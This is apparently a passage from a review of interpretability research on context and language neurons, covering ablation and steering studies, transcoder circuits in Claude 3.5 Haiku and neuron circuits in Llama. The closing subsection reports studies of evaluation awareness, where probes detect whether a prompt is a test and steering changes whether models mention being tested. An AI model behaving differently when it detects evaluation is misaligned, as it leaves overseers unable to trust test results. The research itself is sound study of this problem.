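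### Ablating a context neuron at one position

The published ablations of context neurons apply to every position at once, so they don't separate effects on the current prediction from effects carried over from earlier tokens.

The missing test would ablate the neuron at one position t only and measure the loss there and at every later position:

D(k) = L_{t+k}(ablated at t) − L_{t+k}(intact)

averaged over many positions and texts. D(0) is the effect on the neuron's own prediction, and D(1), D(2) and so on are the effects on later ones. The German neuron suits this test because its activation at one position cannot affect its activation at another. Its output reaches other positions only through attention in later layers, so every later position keeps its normal German signal without any further intervention.

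Small values of D(k) could still matter in total. If D(0) is 0.20 and each of the next 50 values is 0.002, ablating the neuron everywhere would raise the loss by about 0.30, assuming the effects are additive. A third of that increase would come from earlier positions, even though each contributed little. If the change in loss varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.05, distinguishing an effect of 0.002 from zero would take about 2,400 texts.

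The effects may not add up, however. If later attention heads average over 50 tokens, removing the German signal from one of them may do almost nothing, while removing it from all 50 does a lot. Researchers should therefore also ablate whole stretches of text. The losses in this table are invented:

| German signal at earlier positions | At the current position | Loss at the current position |
|---|---|---|
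| Intact | Intact | 3.00 |
| Intact | Ablated | 3.22 |
| Ablated | Intact | 3.06 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 3.32 |

The third row isolates the benefit of earlier activations, which is 0.06 here. The last row is 0.04 larger than the sum of the two separate effects, which would suggest that earlier activations partly make up for a missing current activation.

No published study of a context neuron appears to report either version. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues came close, but they removed a neuron's contribution to an attention head only at the current token, not at earlier positions, and the neuron was not a context neuron. Ma and Rui changed a single position and looked at much later words, but they replaced the whole residual stream instead of one neuron.

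The German trigrams would make a convenient first test. Quirke and colleagues placed each one after 20 common German tokens, so one could ablate the neuron on those tokens and leave it intact on the trigram. If the later layers use only the German signal at the current position, the model should complete the trigram as well as before. If the loss rose, repeating the run with the attention weights frozen at their normal values would show whether the earlier signals mainly affect where the model attends or what information it takes from those positions.

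The effect of earlier activations seems more likely to be small. The model computes the neuron's activation separately at each position in a German text, largely from the same preceding words, so an earlier activation would add little at a later position. Earlier activations might matter more where the nearby words are misleading, such as just after an English quotation in a German article.

Even a large effect would not show that training had shaped the neuron for later tokens, because the neuron could still be a breadcrumb. One could test this by training two copies of Pythia 70M from scratch, one ordinarily and one myopically, and searching both for German neurons. Starting from an existing checkpoint would not work because it would already contain the German neuron. If the myopic model developed an equally accurate German neuron that later positions relied on just as much, training for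 immediate predictions would be enough to explain the neuron.

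## Language neurons that change the language of the output

The detailed work on the German neuron used a model with only six layers. Multilingual models with billions of parameters have thousands of neurons that respond mainly to one or a few languages, and since 2024 researchers have raised or suppressed the activations of whole sets of these neurons. Holding a set of Japanese neurons at activations typical of Japanese text can make a model write Japanese. As with the sentiment unit, this does not by itself show what the neurons do in ordinary use, or what any one of them does.

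### Choosing neurons by entropy

Most of these studies choose their neurons by a method that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced as language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. If p_k is the fraction of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, then

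q_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

The entropy here measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. Tang's team kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then assigned each one to every language in which it was active often enough, which in LLaMA-2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens. The neurons in this example are invented:

| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Entropy | Assigned to |
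|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 | Chinese |
| B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 | Chinese and Japanese, if 0.85 is low enough |
| C | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.39 | None |
| D | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.43 | None, because it is rarely active |

In LLaMA-2 70B, about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons qualified as language-specific. English had 836, and the other languages each had between 4,980 and 6,154. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that shared neurons like these still count as specific to each language.

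These sets are broader than the context neurons described so far. Neuron A is inactive on nearly half of all Chinese tokens, so it may respond to certain kinds of Chinese words rather than Chinese in general. Arora and colleagues describe one Arabic neuron as responding to grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal text, and suspect that many language neurons respond to such subcategories of a language.

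Which neurons count as language-specific also depends on the languages compared and the thresholds used. Neuron B would look specific to Chinese if Japanese were left out of the comparison. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds.

LAPE also ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron is active on every token but three times as strongly in Chinese, its entropy is as high as neuron C's. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of activations in two languages by the area they share:

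overlap = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. This method found English neurons that LAPE cannot detect, because their average activation on English text is negative.

### Suppressing the neurons

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. These are some of the average grades:

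| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Silencing the same number of random neurons made little difference, so the number silenced does not by itself explain the damage. But silencing the Spanish neurons damaged French answers almost as much as silencing the French ones did. In one example, when its Simplified Chinese neurons were silenced, the model answered a Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English phrases.

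*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used a stricter control on Llama-3.1-8B. The study moved each language's neurons to their average activation in the other six languages. This raised the loss by 1.20 in the neurons' own language, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 3.3, but by only 0.006 in the others. Control neurons, chosen in the same numbers from the same layers and moved by as many standard deviations, raised the loss by 0.013 whatever the language. Moving the language neurons also lowered accuracy in their own language by 4.9 percentage points on reading questions and 9.4 on school mathematics, while accuracy in the other languages barely changed.

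A less favourable result comes from Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, who zeroed equally large sets in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Each column shows accuracy after they zeroed the set for that column's language:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
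| Chosen by Le and Li's method | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

The LAPE neurons mattered less than random ones, and Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. Their own method, which traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it, found sets that mattered more. These sets were not very selective, since zeroing the Vietnamese set also lowered the English score to 35.2%.

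The type of test may explain part of the conflict with Tang and colleagues. Choosing an answer from a list requires little writing, and a random set of neurons will include some that the model uses for every language, which LAPE filters out. The LAPE neurons may therefore matter more for producing a language than for answering questions in it. Similarly, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing language neurons made text much harder to predict but did not lower task scores by a comparable amount (*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*).

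Setting a neuron to zero may also be a poor way to switch it off. These models mostly use gated neurons, and researchers usually change the gate's value. In Llama-3.1-8B, that value is positive on only about a quarter of tokens and slightly negative on the rest, so setting it to zero can raise it. Mondal and colleagues also tried setting each neuron to the 10th percentile of its activations. With the Vietnamese neurons of Llama 3.1, the share of exactly correct answers on a question-answering test fell from 41% to 32% at zero and to 10% at the 10th percentile. With the Hindi neurons, it fell from 38% to 23% at zero but only to 37% at the 10th percentile, so neither value reliably switches neurons off.

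### Raising the neurons

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by how well their average activation identified texts in a language. They took the 1,000 neurons with the strongest positive relation to the language and the 1,000 with the strongest negative one, and fixed all of them at their median for that language. The model then wrote 100 texts without a prompt, and a classifier identified the language of each. The figures are averages over six target languages:

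| Model | Normal | Positive neurons only | Negative neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9% | 80% | 39% | 88% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12% | 55% | 60% | 93% |
| Llama-2 7B | 15% | 15% | 21% | 36% |

The negative neurons are less active in the target language than in other languages, so fixing them at their median value for the target language mostly means suppressing them. In BLOOM, fixing only the positive neurons produced Chinese 1% of the time, while fixing only the negative neurons did so 89% of the time. For some languages, keeping certain neurons quiet apparently matters more than activating others. Llama-2 was much harder to steer. About 90% of its training text was English, and each of the other five languages made up at most 0.2%.

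These sets of neurons can also be used to stop a model from answering in a different language from the question, which is a common fault. LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the share rose to 99% and the average grade rose from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%, but the average grade fell from 3.70 to 3.57. They also made the model answer a Spanish question in fluent Chinese by suppressing the Spanish neurons and raising the Chinese ones, although the answer began with the English word "Time".

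It is harder to override the language of the question in general. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, put six simple questions to Llama-3.1-8B in each of 21 languages and tried to force an answer in each of the others. They either replaced each activation with the neuron's average in the target language or added that average to the current activation. With the largest sets they tried, the success rates were:

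| Method | Raise target language | Also suppress question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 33% | 43% |
| Add | 43% | 55% |

Replacing an activation removes its variation from token to token, while adding to it keeps that variation. Suppressing the language of the question helped in both cases, so the two languages seem to compete. When Gurgurov's team suppressed English without raising another language, some of the answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When they suppressed French too, most of the answers that were not in English were in Russian. The new language therefore depends on what the model would otherwise be most likely to write, and not on suppression alone.

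A set of language neurons can work in only one direction. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the 61 English neurons selected by LAPE switched the output to English 97% of the time, but switched it from English to a chosen other language only 1% of the time. The English neurons whose average activation on English text was negative switched the output out of English about 75% of the time. The LAPE neurons can thus cause English output, but the model does not need them to keep writing English.

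### Amplification in 18 languages

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, made the broadest comparison of ways to raise language neurons. They used small and large versions of three models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5 and 7 billion), which specialises in Southeast Asian languages. They chose neurons by LAPE for 18 languages, including Quechua, Swahili and Haitian Creole, and compared six settings:

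- Two settings used values from a separate collection of text in the target language. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence and took either the highest or the median of these averages.
- Two used the neuron's highest activation in the test sentence itself, either replacing every activation with it or adding it to them.
- Two were meant to suppress the neuron, at zero or at the 10th percentile.

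They report that the best settings steered the models to the target language more than 90% of the time. This does not mean that 90% of the outputs changed language. The models received sentences with a fact missing, such as the country whose capital is Dublin, and Rahmanisa's team compared the log-probability of the answer in the target language with that of the same answer in the source language:

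δ = log p(target answer) − log p(source answer)

A trial counted as a success if δ, the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the source answer, rose at all. For example, if the target's log-probability rises from −9.0 to −8.9 and the source's falls from −1.0 to −1.1, δ rises from −8.0 to −7.8. The trial counts as a success, although the source answer is still about 2,400 times as likely as the target.

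The measure is useful for comparing settings. Both values from target-language text had average success rates above 90%. The values from the test sentence succeeded less often, especially when the target language was unlike the source. On Indonesian sentences, setting the Tamil neurons to their highest value in the sentence succeeded in about 1% of trials in Qwen and SeaLLMs. Tamil neurons are hardly active on Indonesian text, so even their highest value there is probably low.

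Setting the Tamil neurons to zero shifted the answers away from Tamil in every trial, in all three small models. If these neurons were already off on Indonesian text and zero meant "off", setting them to zero should have had no consistent effect. Their activations may normally be slightly below zero, and the measure counts even tiny shifts.

The translation results are better evidence that the models changed the language they wrote in. Rahmanisa and colleagues had them translate from English, once with a prompt that named the target language and once with a prompt that said only "the target language". They measured quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The table shows scores before and after raising the target language's neurons:

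| Model and target language | Prompt names the language | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 21.3 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 41.9 → 37.7 | 0.6 → 4.5 |

In the first two rows, raising the neurons made up for almost everything the incomplete prompt had left out. A model can score near 25 only if it writes in the right language most of the time and preserves much of the meaning. When the prompt already named the language, raising the neurons did little or made the translation worse. The method worked much less well in Gemma.

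The effect on knowledge and reasoning depended on whether the neurons matched the language of the test. The ranges below cover the six models, with each model's change averaged over languages:

| Test | Neurons of the same language | Neurons of another language |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.2 to +1.0 points | −1.0 to +0.5 points |
| Commonsense reasoning (XWinograd) | −0.8 to +1.3 points | −7.2 to −3.4 points |
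| Commonsense reasoning (XCOPA) | −0.4 to +0.1 points | −6.0 to −1.4 points |

Some languages gained up to 10 points, but the average gain was close to zero. Raising the activations of the English neurons reliably lowered accuracy on XWinograd, and Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may contribute to reasoning.

### Do the neurons help transfer between languages?

Models learn most tasks best in English, so researchers hoped that raising the activations of a weaker language's neurons would help a model apply what it had learned in English to that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, then testing them in other languages with the activations of the test language's neurons fixed at various values. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, setting the LAPE neurons to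 their average activation changed Llama's accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu.

The results on question answering were less stable. In Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10% when Mondal's team fixed the LAPE neurons at their average activation, but rose to 61% when the team did the same to neurons chosen by another method.

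They also trained the language neurons themselves on the English task, together with the attention layers. This did not help, and training random neurons gave similar results. They suggest that language neurons also carry information the task needs, and that fixing their values destroys it. That could explain why interventions during the test did harm. They also mention a simpler explanation for the training result, which is that training the attention layers may already have been enough.

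Gurgurov and colleagues obtained more positive results by adding to the activations instead of replacing them. Increasing the activations of neurons for one Romance or Germanic language often improved performance in others from the same family. The gains were mostly in translation and question answering, while results for reading comprehension and inference were mixed. Some of the improvement could come from answering in the right language more often rather than from transferring knowledge. They also tested the models without training them on the tasks, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

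Related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama 3.1, about three quarters of the Swedish neurons were also Danish neurons. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on BLOOM in which similar languages did not share noticeably more neurons. The paper proposes choosing a third language as a bridge based on which neurons the languages actually share.

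LAPE may also select the wrong neurons for this purpose. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports two types of neurons that move a model's internal state between regions typical of different languages. One type is mostly language-specific, but the other mostly is not, so a search for neurons active in one language would miss many transfer neurons. A neuron that helps transfer should arguably be active in several languages.

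### How small changes in probability can switch a language

A model writes a text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose that a model writing English has a 1% chance of switching to French at each token and never switches back. After 100 tokens, it will have switched with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose, using invented numbers, that increasing the French neurons' activations adds 1.65 to the log-odds of switching to French at each token. The chance of switching would rise from 1% to 5% per token, and the chance of a switch within 100 tokens would rise to 99.4%. A change of this size could come from the neurons directly raising the probability of common words alone, as the German neuron does in Pythia 70M. The model would not need a separate mechanism for choosing a language, because after a few French words its ordinary predictions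 would favour more French.

The neurons' locations only partly fit this account. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the language neurons of Llama 3.1 were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, where they can affect the next token with little further processing. When Rahmanisa's team amplified the language neurons one layer at a time in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the 19th layer had the largest effect on their measure. In LLaMA-2 70B, however, the second layer alone had about 7,000 language neurons. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons help convert text into a form shared by all languages, and that the late ones convert it back into words. Intervening on all the language neurons at once mixes the effects of both groups.

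Two tests would help to separate these possibilities. The first is to raise the neurons' activations for only the first ten tokens of an answer. If the model then continued in the new language, the words already written would be enough to maintain the switch. The second is to measure the neurons' direct and indirect effects on the first token of the answer, before any new words can influence the result. None of these studies appears to have run either test.

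The interventions also create states that rarely occur in training. Japanese neurons normally have low activations in English text, and in Japanese text their activations normally vary from word to word instead of staying at the median. Adding a neuron's average to its activation has a different problem, because it roughly doubles the neuron's average activation in text that is already in the right language.

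The cases in which LLaMA-2 answered in the wrong language are a better way to study ordinary use. Tang and colleagues speculated that the right neurons were not active enough in these cases. To test this, one could compare the Indonesian neurons' unaltered activations just before the answers that came out in Indonesian and just before those that did not. If the activations did not differ, altering them could still change the output language, but the neurons would not explain the model's own errors.

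Suppressing neurons gives better evidence that a model normally uses them, particularly with matched random neurons as a control. Random sets are less important for showing that a model switched to a particular language, because disturbing random neurons could easily damage the text but would hardly produce fluent Japanese with one set and fluent German with another. Random sets matter more for the small changes in task accuracy. Rahmanisa and colleagues compared their sets with larger, less selective ones, which does not show how much a random set of equal size would change the scores.

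### From a set to a single neuron

An effect of thousands of neurons could come equally from all of them or from only a few. The sets in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* averaged about 425 neurons per language. If each neuron contributed equally to the 1.20 increase in loss, it would account for about 0.003. That is close to the expected effect of the single French neuron in Pythia 6.9B, but this may be a coincidence, because neither study shows that the effects of individual neurons add together.

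Some language neurons have much larger effects than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons for the seven languages, and the newer method also selected 989 of them. Changing only these 989 raised the loss in the neurons' own languages by 0.27 on average, while changing the other 3,598 raised it by 0.10. On average, each neuron chosen by both methods had about nine times as much effect as each of the others. Success at forcing a language also grew slowly with the size of the set. Gurgurov and colleagues reached a 42% success rate with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%.

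When researchers suppress a single neuron, redundancy could hide its importance, as with the French neurons in Pythia. Raising the activation of neurons one at a time would avoid this problem by revealing any neuron that can change the output language by itself. Arora and colleagues looked for a neuron that controls the output language by itself and did not find one.

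## Language representations spread over many units

If no single neuron controls the output language of a large model, the neuron may be the wrong unit for explaining how the model uses context. Many researchers instead describe models in terms of learned features, which a second network derives from the model's activity. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, these features show a language signal combining with a concept to produce a word. Later work on Llama 3.1 found much of the same structure spread over hundreds of ordinary neurons.

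### How learned features differ from neurons

Unlike neurons, which are part of the model, learned features come from a separate network that researchers train afterwards. A sparse autoencoder converts a vector of the model's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping few features active at once. One feature can correspond to a direction across thousands of neurons, which is useful if superposition has spread a concept over them.

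A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so each of its features has input and output weights, like a neuron. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to every later layer. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, define the feature activations at layer ℓ as

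z_ℓ = ReLU(W_enc · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the input to that layer's MLP. The predicted output of the MLP at layer k is then

Σ_{ℓ≤k} W_dec(ℓ→k) · z_ℓ + c_k

where b_ℓ and c_k are constant vectors. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers substitute such a transcoder for the MLP layers to get a "replacement model", in which they can follow the influence of one feature on another.

The replacement model only approximates the original, so it needs error terms to make up the difference. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Because a feature can write to all later layers, the transcoder may show in one step what the original model computes in several. Researchers therefore treat the replacement model's circuits as hypotheses and test them by changing the features' activations in the original model.

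### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the same question in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be a word such as "large", "grand" or "大". They describe the computation roughly as follows:

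1. On the word "small", "petit" or "小", early features represent its meaning of size.
2. At the quotation mark, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite, whatever the language.
3. These antonym features change where some attention heads attend, which helps turn "small" into "large". Features that favour words for "large" in many languages then become active.
4. Meanwhile, features in the first few layers track the language at the quotation mark. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document.
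5. The language features and the features for "large" together activate output features such as "large in Chinese", which raise the logit of the right word.

The third step is the least certain because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call it a kind of counterexample that shows a weakness in their approach.

The researchers put 27 features in the groups shared between languages, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. So the model seems to use the same kinds of features in each language, but not always the same individual features.

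To test the account, Lindsey's team suppressed one group of features at a time and activated another in its place:

| Part of the question | Where they changed it | What they inserted | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the quotation mark | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word asked about | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
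| Language | First few layers, at the quotation mark | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share them. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation. The answer changed at about four times normal in all three languages. The features may need such strong activation because their group contains only part of what the model uses to represent the operation.

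When researchers switch a model's language by changing whole sets of neurons, the words already written in the new language may help maintain the switch. Here the change affected the first word of the answer, when the only preceding text was the prompt in the original language. A language signal can therefore determine the output language even when no earlier words are in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concepts are multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depend more on the combined output features. The English quotation-mark features work partly by double inhibition. One of them suppresses a feature that lowers the logit of "large" and raises the logits of its equivalents in Romance languages, so the logit of "large" rises.

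They also checked whether shared features were common outside these prompts, using paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. If A and B are the sets of features active anywhere in a paragraph and its translation, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 400 features were active on the English text and 500 on the French, with 300 in common, the overlap would be 300 out of the 600 features active on either text, or 0.5. Translations shared more features in the middle layers than unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages did, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was largest between languages with different scripts.

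These findings all come from selected cases. Lindsey's team say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Comparing the circuit with the German gate

In both Claude and Pythia 70M, a language signal affects what the model does with other information. In Pythia, that information is a fixed n-gram, and each German phrase leads to one completion. In Claude, it is a concept that leads to different words in different languages, and the same language features work for other concepts. A model can therefore represent every combination of 1,000 concepts and ten languages with 1,010 separate signals instead of 10,000, although it still needs weights that connect the signals to the right words.

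It is less clear that the language signal acts as a gate in Claude. Suppose the concept "large" adds 3 to the logits of all words with that meaning, and French adds 3 to the logits of all French words:

| Word | From the concept | From the language | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grand | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.91 |
| large | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| petit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

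The softmax gives "grand" a high probability even though no unit responds to the combination of French and "large". Replacing the French signal with an English one would make "large" the most likely word, just as in the experiment. The result of the swap is therefore consistent with either a gate or two separate additions to the logits.

The combined output features suggest that Claude does more than add the language and concept signals together, particularly for languages other than English. Removing the language signal and measuring the gap between the logits of "grand" and "petit" could test this. The gap should stay the same if the signal only adds an equal amount to the logits of all French words, but shrink if it gates the concept's effect on those words.

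Claude's quotation-mark features also differ from context neurons because they respond to one kind of token in one language, much as a unit might respond to "return" only in Go code. Harrasse and colleagues found something closer to a context neuron in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. In the last layers, a small set of very frequently active features depended on the language, and changing them suppressed one language and substituted another. Features in early layers that indicated the output language also appeared after quotation marks, but not consistently in other contexts, so the exact features found in Claude may depend on the form of the prompt.

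Harrasse's team found evidence that languages share representations in a model's middle layers. The team scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages, using the entropy measure that Tang and colleagues applied to neurons. Features were most multilingual in the middle layers of the team's 12-layer models, and Llama 3.2 1B had a similar pattern, but four-layer models did not. The pattern also appeared in a 12-layer model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Shared representations therefore do not require a dominant language, though this does not explain why English is the default in Claude.

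### Finding small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether a circuit needs learned features. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They used four sentence patterns and measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each pattern, they chose the circuit's units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

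A good circuit should be able to do the task by itself, and the model should fail without it. If m is the average logit difference, the two measures are

faithfulness = (m_circuit only − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

completeness = (m_circuit removed − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

where "none" means that every unit is fixed at its average activation, and "circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit is. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.2 with every unit ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/3.8, or 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/3.8, or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0.

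Neurons did better than in earlier comparisons partly because Arora's team used the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier work had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The team suggests this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors computations aligned with individual neurons.

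The other change concerned how they ranked the neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would be slow, so they estimated the importance of a neuron with activation v from a gradient:

importance ≈ Δv × ∂m/∂v

Here Δv is the change in the neuron's activation when the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. A gradient can be misleading in a highly nonlinear model, so they computed it in a version of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations. They still tested the resulting circuits by ablation in the original model.

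With both changes, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and sparse autoencoders no longer had an advantage. Arora and colleagues didn't compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders, so the result doesn't show that neurons would match the circuits in Claude on the same measures.

A less direct comparison comes from researchers who repeated some of the Claude experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One task was to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model prefer the state to its capital in most of the 50 questions.

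Language was spread over more neurons. Arora's team asked the model for the opposites of six words, including "big", "fast" and "hot", in nine languages, using 54 prompts in total. For each neuron and language, they computed the AUROC, which is the probability that the neuron's importance was higher on a random prompt in that language than on a random prompt in another. The AUROC is 0.5 if the neuron has no relation to the language and 1 if its importance is always higher on prompts in that language. They found hundreds of neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for some language. These neurons were present at all depths of the model but concentrated in the last layers.

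Some of these neurons are not context neurons. The six prompts in a language differ only in the word they ask about, so a neuron that responds to any other word in them can also separate that language's prompts perfectly from the rest. One of the English neurons with a score of 1 is in the first layer, and its automatic description links it to the word "Answer", which appeared in the prompts. Testing these neurons on varied text would show how many track a language more generally.

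The neurons also differed widely in importance. The most important Hindi neuron, in the last layer, received an average attribution of 24% on Hindi prompts and zero on the others. The top neuron for Arabic received 9%, and those for the other seven languages received less than 5%. These percentages refer to the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. If those tokens are all Hindi, a neuron that raises every Hindi word equally will score highly without helping the model choose among them. The Hindi neuron could therefore work much like the direct push in Pythia. Attribution only estimates how much a neuron matters, so ablating this one on ordinary Hindi text would be a good test.

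Arora and colleagues also found tens of neurons for the concepts and for broader qualities such as temperature. For instance, one neuron in an early layer responds to both German and Spanish words for "cold". However, they found no neuron that represented the request for an opposite in every prompt, whereas Claude's transcoder had a group of features for this. The difference may come from the units studied (neurons or transcoder features) or from the models. Researchers would need to apply both methods to the same model to tell which.

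These results make neurons practical units for tracing a computation again. Using neurons requires no extra training or error terms, and ablating them changes an actual part of the model. But the results do not revive the idea that each function has its own neuron. A circuit of 200 neurons for choosing between two verb forms is small relative to the model but still hard for a person to interpret, as Arora's team acknowledge. A neuron can also be essential to one task and do unrelated things in others, so a small circuit is not evidence that its neurons are monosemantic. Learned features have a similar problem, since they can split one concept into several units.

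### Representations of being tested

The patent neurons in Pythia raised the possibility that a model could use context to detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts from three benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, with real conversations between users and chatbots. In all six models studied, a linear probe at the best layer separated the benchmark prompts from the conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Moving the activations along the probe's direction significantly changed how often several of the models mentioned that they were being tested.

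This is evidence of a context representation that affects behaviour, but what it represents is uncertain. Benchmark questions differ from user conversations in topic and style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly detect mathematics problems or carefully worded questions. Models that represented the difference more clearly also did not necessarily mention a test more often.

The effect depends on how researchers intervene. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish tests from real use in 35 open models, usually best near the middle layers. But in three models, adding the corresponding direction at a single layer changed a behavioural score by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the main experiments changed several layers at once. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses a model trained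 to write a marker when it classifies a prompt as a test, changing the activations worked less well than adding a sentence to the prompt. The marker almost disappeared when that sentence stated that the scenario was not an evaluation.
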